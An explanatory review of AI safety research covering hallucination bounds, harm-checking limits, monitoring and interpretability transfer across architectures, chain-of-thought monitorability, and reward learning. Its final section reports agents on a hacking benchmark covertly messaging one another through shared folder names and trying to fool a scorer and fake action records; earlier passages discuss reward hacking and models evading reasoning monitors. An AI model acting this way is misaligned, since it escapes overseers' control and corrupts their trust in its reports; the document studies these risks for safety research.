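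Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody can improve the general bound by much. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises the facts in its training data and mixes them with random unseen statements at suitable rates. Its error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, though they note that it would make a poor language model. This result doesn't put an upper limit on the errors of real models, which may also forget facts that appeared fifty times.

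*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must make some errors from the conclusion that its error rate will be close to the probability of facts missing from its data. Both depend on there being many more unseen statements than true ones. One version of the proof no longer guarantees errors once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it leaves out, though the model may still make errors.

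Later training can reduce errors by giving up calibration in this sense. A model could learn to answer "I don't know" or look up a date before stating it. It could also learn to avoid obscure facts, so that its output no longer matches the mix of facts in its training data. In the formula, a miscalibration of 15 percentage points would reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to 5%. A model that only repeats one true sentence makes no errors, but it is useless and very badly calibrated.

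The proof does not depend on whether the model is an LSTM, a transformer or a diffusion model. It would not directly cover a system like LeCun's JEPA, which predicts internal representations, unless developers also made it generate statements. Even for ordinary language models, the exact error rate depends on design. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tried to turn the bound into an equation and found that the weights for its two main terms varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. A forecaster who knows only the data can therefore calculate a minimum error rate for a calibrated model, but needs the model itself to measure the actual rate.

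### Why no program can check every other program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. Developers therefore cannot use a perfect test that works on any design to avoid predicting how an unfamiliar system will behave.

Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the question about harm to this one:

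1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any harmless program T with an input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then harms humans.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and otherwise never reaches its harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no program can determine this in every case, the checker can't exist.

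"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that no procedure can be guaranteed to contain a superintelligence, because containing it would require deciding whether it will do harm, and no procedure can decide that in every case.

The proof applies to every architecture because it covers all possible programs, but this also limits what it shows about any particular one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), although generally pessimistic about control, notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Anyone can verify that a program that only adds two numbers and prints the result will stop for every pair of numbers. A developer can write larger programs under similar restrictions, with a fixed limit on every loop and a short list of permitted actions, so that a checker can analyze them.

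A checker can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose it labels each program "proven safe" or "not proven safe", and the operator runs only programs labelled "proven safe". Such a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but undecidability means that it will reject some harmless ones, however good it is. Developers can make these rejections less common by designing programs that are easy to check.

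Today's language models are hard to verify mainly because they have billions of weights, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers the real world, and because the consequences depend on what people and other machines do with the output. Undecidability is a lesser obstacle, since a transformer produces each token with a fixed number of operations and that computation always stops. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case in the proof. Its developer can restrict which programs it may run and for how long, but has to set those limits when building the agent.

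The conclusion about containment is also narrower than the title suggests, because an operator who cuts off all of a system's outputs doesn't need to predict which of them would do harm. *On Controllability of AI* reports a general view among researchers that nobody could keep up such confinement. That view is a judgement about engineering and human behaviour, and limits on what can be computed don't determine whether it is right.

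For safety policy, the theorem mainly implies that an authority can't plan to wait for an unknown design and then run a universal test on it. The authority would have to require developers to build systems that someone can check. The theorem gives no estimate of how many systems are harmful or how much harm they would do.

### An upper bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm. The paper considers a guard that estimates this probability and could block any action for which the bound is too high.

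The guard starts with a set of theories about how the world works and gives each a prior probability. As data arrive, it updates these by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also implies a probability of harm for any proposed action. If the true theory were known, the guard could use that theory's probability. Since it isn't known, the guard must never rule out the true theory.

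Evidence can by chance lower the probability the guard assigns to the true theory, but is unlikely to lower it very far. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. If the guard has ten theories with priors of 10% each and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

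From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a first bound, which holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

P(harm) ≤ largest value of [P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

They also derive a version that uses only the theories that remain plausible. In the example, the guard can ignore every theory below 0.5% and use the most pessimistic of the rest, because the true theory is very probably among them. Suppose three theories remain above that level and give these figures for a proposed action, while the other seven share the last 1% and predict no harm:

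| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 8% | 0.2% |
| C | 1% | 3% |

Averaging over all the theories gives a probability of harm of about 0.06%. The first bound is 6%, and the bound that uses only plausible theories is 3%. If the operator tolerates a risk of 1%, a guard using the average would allow the action, and a guard using either bound would block it. A guard that uses a bound will therefore block many harmless actions, but the average has no comparable guarantee if theory C is true.

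The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the guard uses. If all ten theories leave out some way of doing harm, they can all wrongly predict that an action is safe. Adding more theories makes this less likely but leaves less prior probability for each. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, the guard has to check each action against every theory with a probability above one in 20 million. Some of those will probably predict disaster from almost any action, so the guard would block nearly everything. The developer also has to assume a minimum for the true theory's prior, and can't check it because nobody knows which theory is true.

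A guard with a good set of theories must still calculate their probabilities correctly. An exact calculation is probably infeasible for a set rich enough to describe the real world, and the proof doesn't automatically cover an approximation. The theories also need to represent harm in a form the guard can compute, including harm that appears only after several steps.

All of these assumptions concern the guard's design, so the agent that proposes the actions could be a transformer, a JEPA or something nobody has thought of yet. In principle, developers could build the guard before they know the agent's architecture. But they would also have to make sure that the agent can act only through the guard, since the bound doesn't cover actions that the guard doesn't check.

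## Which safety findings have carried over from one architecture to another?

Researchers can prove few useful facts about every possible AI design, so most of what they know comes from experiments on particular systems. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that experimental findings often generalise very far, even across qualitative changes in what systems can do. He thought this was consistent with his view that current trends are a poor guide to the future of machine learning, because a trend can break while a finding about how networks behave still holds. Researchers still have to work out which generalisation is right and what might stop it from holding.

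### Steinhardt's three examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after the image classifier AlexNet began the modern era of deep learning. By 2022 developers had changed architectures, adopted pretraining (training on a large general dataset before a specific task) and built models that could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, but Steinhardt still knew of no neural network that was immune. The main remedy, training on such examples, was also the same across these systems and only partly effective. Chatbots released since then have the same weakness. People still find inputs that make them produce what their developers trained them to refuse.

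Steinhardt's second example was data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that a pretrained network needs fewer labelled examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining data reduces the number further. He bet that this would hold in almost any domain. With reasoning models, the pattern has since extended to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could train R1 without worked solutions because its base model had already learned enough from text to get some answers right.

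Steinhardt was less sure about behaviour in situations that the training data did not cover. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he put neural networks at about 8 if their training data were reasonably diverse and their accuracy on familiar cases was high. An image model trained only in the United States might not recognise a French street sign, but it would probably ignore the text or treat the sign as a similar American one. He thought a proficient network generalises in one of a few plausible ways.

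A plausible generalisation can still be harmful. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were in a situation their developer had not planned for, and they acted competently, not randomly. This is consistent with Steinhardt's description, but it also shows why 8 out of 10 may not be good enough for a system that can act on other people's computers.

Steinhardt's own hopes for safety rest on this third example. A system that learns from human approval might learn to do what people want or to fool them. If these are two of only a few ways the system would naturally generalise, developers need very little extra information to select the right one. They can't get it from approval alone, because successful deception also wins approval. Steinhardt thought they had a good chance of getting it from better interpretability tools, which examine what a network computes internally.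 His optimism therefore depends partly on whether such tools still work when the architecture changes.

### The phage group

Steinhardt supported his claim with the history of the phage group, researchers who helped found molecular biology by studying viruses that infect bacteria. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which others used to develop genetic engineering, and Jacques Monod's later work on a bacterium revealed how cells in general switch genes on and off. Some biologists of the time had doubted that studying anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms.

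Unlike neural networks, all living things share ancestors. Steinhardt granted this, but replied that shared ancestry did not guarantee that findings would carry over between species, since gene regulation differs somewhat between bacteria and humans. The mechanism that makes a finding generalise is often obvious only in hindsight.

One reader pointed out that the phage group already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans might share. AI researchers are more like aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about intelligent life on Earth without having met any, and who might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. This is a good objection, but it applies most strongly to a system that has nothing in common with today's. Researchers can directly test which findings carry over between the transformer and its nearest rivals.

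### Testing transformer methods on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. Both are recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that can train in parallel, like the linear layers in hybrid models.

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. Researchers gave a model pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, averaged the difference in the model's internal activations, and added that average to its activations on new questions. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In a transformer of similar size trained on the same data, the largest change was 0.2. Steering had little or no effect on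 sycophancy in either model. The researchers could also steer a recurrent model by altering its memory, and combining this with the change to its activations strengthened the effect slightly.

The tuned lens translates a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, so researchers can see how the prediction develops across layers. It worked on the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV, with predictions improving from layer to layer as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues explain that the method relies on each layer adding a correction to a running total, with a normalisation step before each layer. Both architectures and almost all recent transformers are arranged this way. The original 2017 transformer normalised at a different point, and it is unclear whether the tuned lens would work on it. Having this arrangement may therefore matter more for transfer than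 being a transformer.

The third method looks for knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to recognise correct answers to easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the better probes scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the matching transformer. On two of the eleven tasks, the probes did about as well as chance on both architectures, so the method's failures carried over too. A detector that used probe outputs to flag hard Bob questions as unusual scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

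The probe is the most interesting of the three for safety, but this test was easy because a model that makes mistakes after a keyword has not learned to hide anything from a probe. Steinhardt accepts that measurements would fail against an AI that was much smarter than people and altered its own representations to evade measurement, and thinks developers must never train such a system.

### Do different architectures learn the same things?

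Steering and probes use a model's representations without explaining how the model computes with them. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether two architectures form similar representations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or topic.

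Researchers compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They used an autoencoder to extract features from each model, then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different random start and 0.81 for a second autoencoder on the same Pythia. Switching to Mamba therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the transformer did. The researchers found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of features, so the result also depended on having a tool that does not assume a particular architecture.

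The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one word or punctuation mark, while most complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers also warn that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and the rare ones they miss might differ more between the two models. Since both models learned from the same data, the experiment can't show how much of the similarity would remain if they had learned from different data.

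Wang and colleagues then traced how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a language model tends to predict "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head records which word came before each word, and another uses that record to find the earlier "Harry" and copy what followed it. Mamba has no attention heads, so a search for those two would have found nothing, but it follows nearly the same steps. It merges neighbouring words with a small filter, stores the result in its memory and retrieves it later. However, it stores the information about "Potter" one position late, and the researchers don't know why.

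Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. This is weaker evidence than the earlier result, although it sounds stronger. They counted two features as aligned if both were active on more than 35% of the tokens that activated either one, a threshold they chose after seeing the data. The best pair reached only 41%. They did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance, so it is unclear whether 35% is high.

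Other evidence points to differences between architectures. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues disrupted parts of Mamba and GPT-2 that seemed to hold factual knowledge, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by between 46% and 475%. GPT-2's rose by about 20% for two kinds and fell for the other seven. They conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping places. However, their GPT-2 was trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles and Mamba on a much larger and more varied collection, so the training data could explain some of the difference.

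These results are compatible because two models may represent much the same things but store them so differently that damage to one part has very different effects in each. The similarity is encouraging for safety methods that read features, but methods that edit or delete knowledge would need fresh tests on each architecture.

### Hybrids and diffusion models

Hybrids of attention and linear layers are a more practical test because companies already release them. Earlier research had traced the retrieval of information from a prompt to a few attention heads. According to *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), Bick and colleagues found in 2025 that some heads gather nearby information into a single token and others search those tokens for the one that matches the question. Transformers do this explicitly through attention, and state-space models such as Mamba approximate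 it. In a hybrid, the attention layers might seem to do all the retrieval.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that in hybrid models, an attention layer looks up an entry in a list, but the linear layers before it determine which entry. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, they also copied the output of a later block of linear layers from a run on one question into a run on another question about the same list. The model then answered the first question in 97% to 99% of cases.

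This part of the mechanism carried over surprisingly well to another architecture. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding blocks in IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses a different kind of linear layer, with blocks from Qwen3.5. Granite's retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94% without any change to either model's weights. In larger Qwen models, however, this function is spread over several blocks, so a map of the small model would not be accurate for the large one. The task was also artificial and very simple. A monitor based on the older finding would have covered the attention layers but missed the place where the search target is set.

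Researchers had to redesign part of the sparse autoencoder method to use it on diffusion language models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models. Because these models work on partly masked text, the researchers had to decide whether to train on the masked positions or the visible ones. They also needed new rules for steering, because they had to repeat the intervention in each pass over the text.

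With those changes, the autoencoders found features that people could interpret. In the deepest layers, steering typically scored two to ten times higher than in comparable ordinary models, on a measure that combines the strength of the intended concept with the fluency of the text. Part of the advantage may come from generating text in 30 passes, which gives 30 chances to intervene. A new design can therefore make some kinds of control easier.

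### Reading a model's reasoning

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written workings) for signs of a harmful plan. This method depends more on the model's design than any other method here.

Reading a transformer's written reasoning is useful because the model can't do much sequential reasoning without writing. Within one pass through the network, each layer can use results only from the layers below it. A transformer with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers of dependent computation before it has to write a token and read it back in to continue. Short reasoning can stay hidden inside the layers, but a long plan has to pass through text at some point.

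In what is often called latent reasoning, a model feeds a vector of numbers from its upper layers back into its lower ones instead of writing a token. This lets it pass along far more information at each step, since a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17. Developers have a reason to want the larger channel, but an overseer would see only numbers until the final answer appeared.

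Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes up their warning and names two threats to this ability: architectures that use latent reasoning, and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It proposes that developers track whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. These measures describe a model's default behaviour and do not account for strategic attempts to mislead readers.

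A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor without a change in architecture. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes. A developer may penalise a model when a monitor flags its reasoning, which can teach the model to write reasoning that the monitor accepts. A developer may also accidentally expose the reasoning to the grading process. Because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, training aimed at one can also change the other. The paper adds another cause, a reward that does not match what the developer wants.

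A developer who bases a safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring has to make assumptions about future designs. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that the most advanced AIs would have to "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". If they don't, it suggests training another model to translate their internal reasoning into text. Developers would then have to check that the translation was faithful, which is close to the interpretability problem that written reasoning lets them avoid. The roadmap also calls for testing what models can do without writing anything down, to establish that they can't cause a catastrophe in a single pass.

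### Do today's systems tell us anything about AGI?

Every test so far has compared one trained language model with another. In the 2023 forum post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that such tests provide little evidence about the systems that matter most.

Ruthenis writes that the traditional concern about AGI is about agents that model the world and plan as humans do, but with far greater power and different values. The only known examples of anything similar are humans, who deceive each other and fight over small differences in values. He accepts studies showing that language models do not plot in secret, but concludes that these models lack something that general intelligence needs, and that AGI may well be dangerous anyway. In his view, the same limit makes language models safe and keeps them from being generally capable, so a developer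 who removes it to make a model more capable will also remove what makes it safe.

He describes how this could go wrong. A researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe. Later, the researcher finds an architectural change that overcomes some limitation, without noticing that the old conclusion depended on that limitation. The researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model with a small improvement, so nobody looks for the danger.

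One commenter on the post replied that an AI built from language models might do all its serious planning in text. Such an AI could be powerful even if each pass through the network were too weak for hidden plotting, and current work on monitoring would apply to it directly. The commenter gave about a 15% chance to an AI that could automate research but not plan within a single pass. Another commenter thought this was much more likely, because developers have a strong incentive to keep architectures that train in parallel, and these can do only limited sequential reasoning in one pass.

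The commenters disagreed about whether Mamba shares this limit. One expected that a transformer could manage only a certain number of hidden steps, but that Mamba would have no such limit because it carries a memory forward. Another argued that the limit applies to Mamba for very similar theoretical reasons. The second view fits how Mamba works. Its designers restricted how the memory can change from one token to the next so that the model could be trained in parallel, and the LSTM has no such restriction. Whether a recurrent design trains in parallel may matter more for monitoring than the fact that it is recurrent.

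A third commenter doubted that even text-based planning would help for long, because training can reward a model for concealing its thoughts and developers were already working on designs whose reasoning does not have to pass through text. The commenter hoped researchers could find out which training methods preserve honest reasoning, and that governments and laboratories would then agree to use them.

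Others objected to the title, arguing that researchers can learn about future risks from careful experiments on current models, for instance by deliberately training a model to have a dangerous trait and studying how it develops. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate and agreed that current systems provide some evidence about how training shapes behaviour. His main point, he wrote, was that an AGI's thinking may involve processes that don't occur inside today's models.

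Another critic asked why humans should be the model for AGI. An analogy supports a prediction only if the same causes operate in both cases. Humans also tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. Ruthenis answered that nobody knows which of these traits come with general intelligence, and that when extinction is possible, the burden of proof lies with those who say a new system is safe.

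Some of Ruthenis's expectations now look wrong. He thought language models could grow a thousandfold under the existing training setup without becoming agents. He also expected that turning them into agents through written reasoning would take too much compute, so a better architecture would come first. Reasoning models appeared the next year, and by July 2026 agents built on such models were attacking a company on their own. Ruthenis could reply that reinforcement learning had changed the training setup, and that he had allowed that his claim might not cover modified language models. In that case, the dangerous change still came without a new architecture, and today's systems provide relevant data because they have become more like the agents he worried about.

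His warning about outdated conclusions is more convincing than his title. For anyone who relies on a safety finding, following that warning means writing down what the finding depends on and testing it again when that changes.

### What the findings depend on

The table sorts findings by what they seem to depend on most. The sorting is partly judgement, since few experiments changed only one thing at a time. Adversarial examples are left out because they have persisted through all four kinds of change.

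| Main dependence | Findings | Changes that call for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples needed; Mamba and a transformer trained on the same text form similar features; calibrated models make errors on facts they have seen once | A move from text to video or sensor data, or to data from the system's own actions |
| Training objective | Methods for training autoencoders on ordinary language models need changes for diffusion models; reinforcement learning can make written reasoning less informative | Predicting masked text or internal representations; new rewards |
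| Architecture | The tuned lens needs layers that add to a running total; retrieval follows similar steps in different parts of the network; the exponent of a scaling law may change | Removal of a shared part; a different kind of memory; much larger models |
| Form of output | People can monitor long reasoning while the model has to write it down | Reasoning in internal vectors; text that the model revises over many passes |

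## How useful has safety work on systems that did not yet exist turned out to be?

Experiments on existing architectures show whether a finding survives a change that has already happened. The history of AI safety provides a different test, because researchers made predictions and built methods for future systems well before the first large language model, and some of those systems now exist. A prediction counts only if its author wrote it down beforehand and it could have turned out false, and a method counts if the people who built the later systems used it.

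### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published a year before the transformer appeared, described five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents. Its example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest route (a side effect), or cover up messes because it earns reward for not seeing any (reward hacking). Its owners can't check every decision, such as whether something it threw away belonged to somebody, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use habits from the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

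Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could already study in experiments. They thought debates about superintelligence could become speculative and imprecise. They discussed only reinforcement learning and supervised learning, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

Amodei and colleagues' clearest prediction was that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments became more complex. They gave several reasons. A reward usually measures what an agent perceives, so a cleaning robot's reward may not reflect the true state of the office. A more capable agent has more strategies available and is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the reward. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could also tamper with whatever computes its reward. They already had examples from very different systems. In one, a genetic algorithm meant to design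 a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small games on a grid. Two standard reinforcement-learning agents learned to collect the visible reward well but failed the tests of whether they were doing what the designer wanted. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent had a way to handle a reward that left out part of what the designer wanted.

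The prediction about reward hacking has held up well. None of the causes of reward hacking depends on architecture. In July 2026, hundreds of language-model agents attacked a company, largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer.

The remedies have a weaker record. To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the environment, but noted that a robot penalised this way would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. They also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence. Neither idea became a standard safeguard for language models. Their suggestions for scalable oversight were much more useful.

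### Learning from human preferences

Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of human judgements, and named Atari games as a place to start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this on Atari games and simulated robots. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
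2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to earn high scores from it.

If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even in easy cases. This lowers the figure to 84%.

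With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, close to the $25 spent on computing.

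In the same experiments, the reward model learned only part of the true goal when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations and tested the method on nine games. The agents beat simple imitation in seven games and outperformed humans in two, but some still exploited errors in the reward model.

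OpenAI later applied the method to language models, asking people to compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) is the strongest success in the record. It was published in the same month as the transformer, and developers later used its method on far larger networks and for a completely different task, training language models. The human comparisons, the formula for turning them into a reward, and the training loop all carried over. The method's weakness carried over too, and a language model trained too hard against a reward model learns to score well on it even when its answers get worse.

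The method transferred because it requires only that people can compare a system's outputs and that training can change its behaviour. Most learned systems would meet these conditions, including a robot based on LeCun's JEPA. But the method works badly when people can't tell which output is better, which is the harder part of the problem Amodei and colleagues described.

### MIRI's theory of reliable agents

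In the same years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on mathematical questions that did not depend on any existing system. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that foundational research can start early and make later systems easier to align. The largest group of questions MIRI considered tractable, which it called highly reliable agent design, concerned designs that would reliably pursue given objectives even in situations their programmers never imagined. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this work as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

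One question was how an agent could trust a more capable successor. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, so it might try to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to prove that whatever this system proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a consistent system able to express arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. In its work on "tiling agents", MIRI looked for ways to continue this chain indefinitely without weakening the proof system.

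Another question was how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. The trillionth digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's 2016 paper "Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that treats probabilities as market prices, and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm can run in principle but is far too slow to use in practice.

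MIRI's supporters hoped such theory might make researchers less confused about reasoning and agency, so that they could predict and fix problems in systems that others built. Alternatively, it might become precise enough for someone to build an agent from it.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued for starting safety work before a system's architecture is known. He expected a theory of logical and factual uncertainty to help with many designs, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with both. He also worried about early choices that are hard to reverse. In the 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security flaws as a result. He cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of theory that later proved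 useful to engineers.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated that this research had about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems. Even if it matured while other safety research stayed small, he thought it had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned systems. He lowered this to 10% to allow for other research that might make it unnecessary.

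His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few of the outside researchers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy thought the work would do much to reduce risk. Much of his remaining confidence in the work came from the possibility that advanced systems would be very different from the machine learning of 2017.

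Daniel Dewey still favoured giving MIRI's agent design work enough funding to continue, because hardly anyone else would do it. A forum discussion of his assessment, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, includes a similar argument for a portfolio of approaches, which is that MIRI covered possibilities the rest of the field had left out because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring.

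So far, Dewey's doubts look justified. Developers of leading language models do not appear to use tiling agents or logical induction, and MIRI has moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. But the best case for the research always rested on future systems unlike today's, and no one has yet built such a system to test it on. Other parts of MIRI's agenda spread more widely. Dewey noted in 2017 that academic researchers had already taken up corrigibility, the problem of building a system that accepts correction.

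Dewey's preferred alternative has a mixed record. He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, so that a very harmful decision would require a series of steps that people had endorsed. Learning from human feedback did become standard, but developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. People judged many of these models' outputs without approving the reasoning that produced them.

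### Did early writers expect AI to misunderstand people?

Some predictions are hard to score because people disagree about what was claimed. In a 2023 forum post, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote the 2024 paper on evaluations) argued that MIRI's researchers had been too pessimistic about human values, which they had often described as complex and hard to specify for a machine. By 2023, GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and developers could use those judgements in training. Barnett thought this solved a large part of what the early writers had considered difficult.

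Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had expected a superintelligence to know what people want and not care, and had never expected it to misunderstand them. They said the difficulty was getting it to act on human values.

Older texts support this reply. In 2014, Bostrom described an AI that understands its programmers meant something else by "make us happy" and still pursues the goal they literally gave it. But Barnett had said that GPT-4 provided something close to a function for human values that people can inspect and use. He distinguished this from a system that understands those values, and had not accused MIRI of expecting AI to lack that understanding. The replies are right that GPT-4's ability to judge human values doesn't show what a system will pursue, but as Barnett says, early writing gave readers little reason to expect such a useful judge before superintelligence.

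Dewey's assessment quotes an earlier argument by Paul Christiano that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. This argument has held up better than either side's reading of the older texts, because modern language models have that much understanding. The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence on the separate question of whether a system will act on that understanding during a long task.

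### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. OpenAI later invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to investigate what the agents did and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

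The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all install software through the same internal server. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task discovered that other agents could read the names of folders it created there, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used folder names as a message board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. They built easier versions of their target programs, tried to learn how the scorer worked, and developed tools to fake the record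 of their actions.

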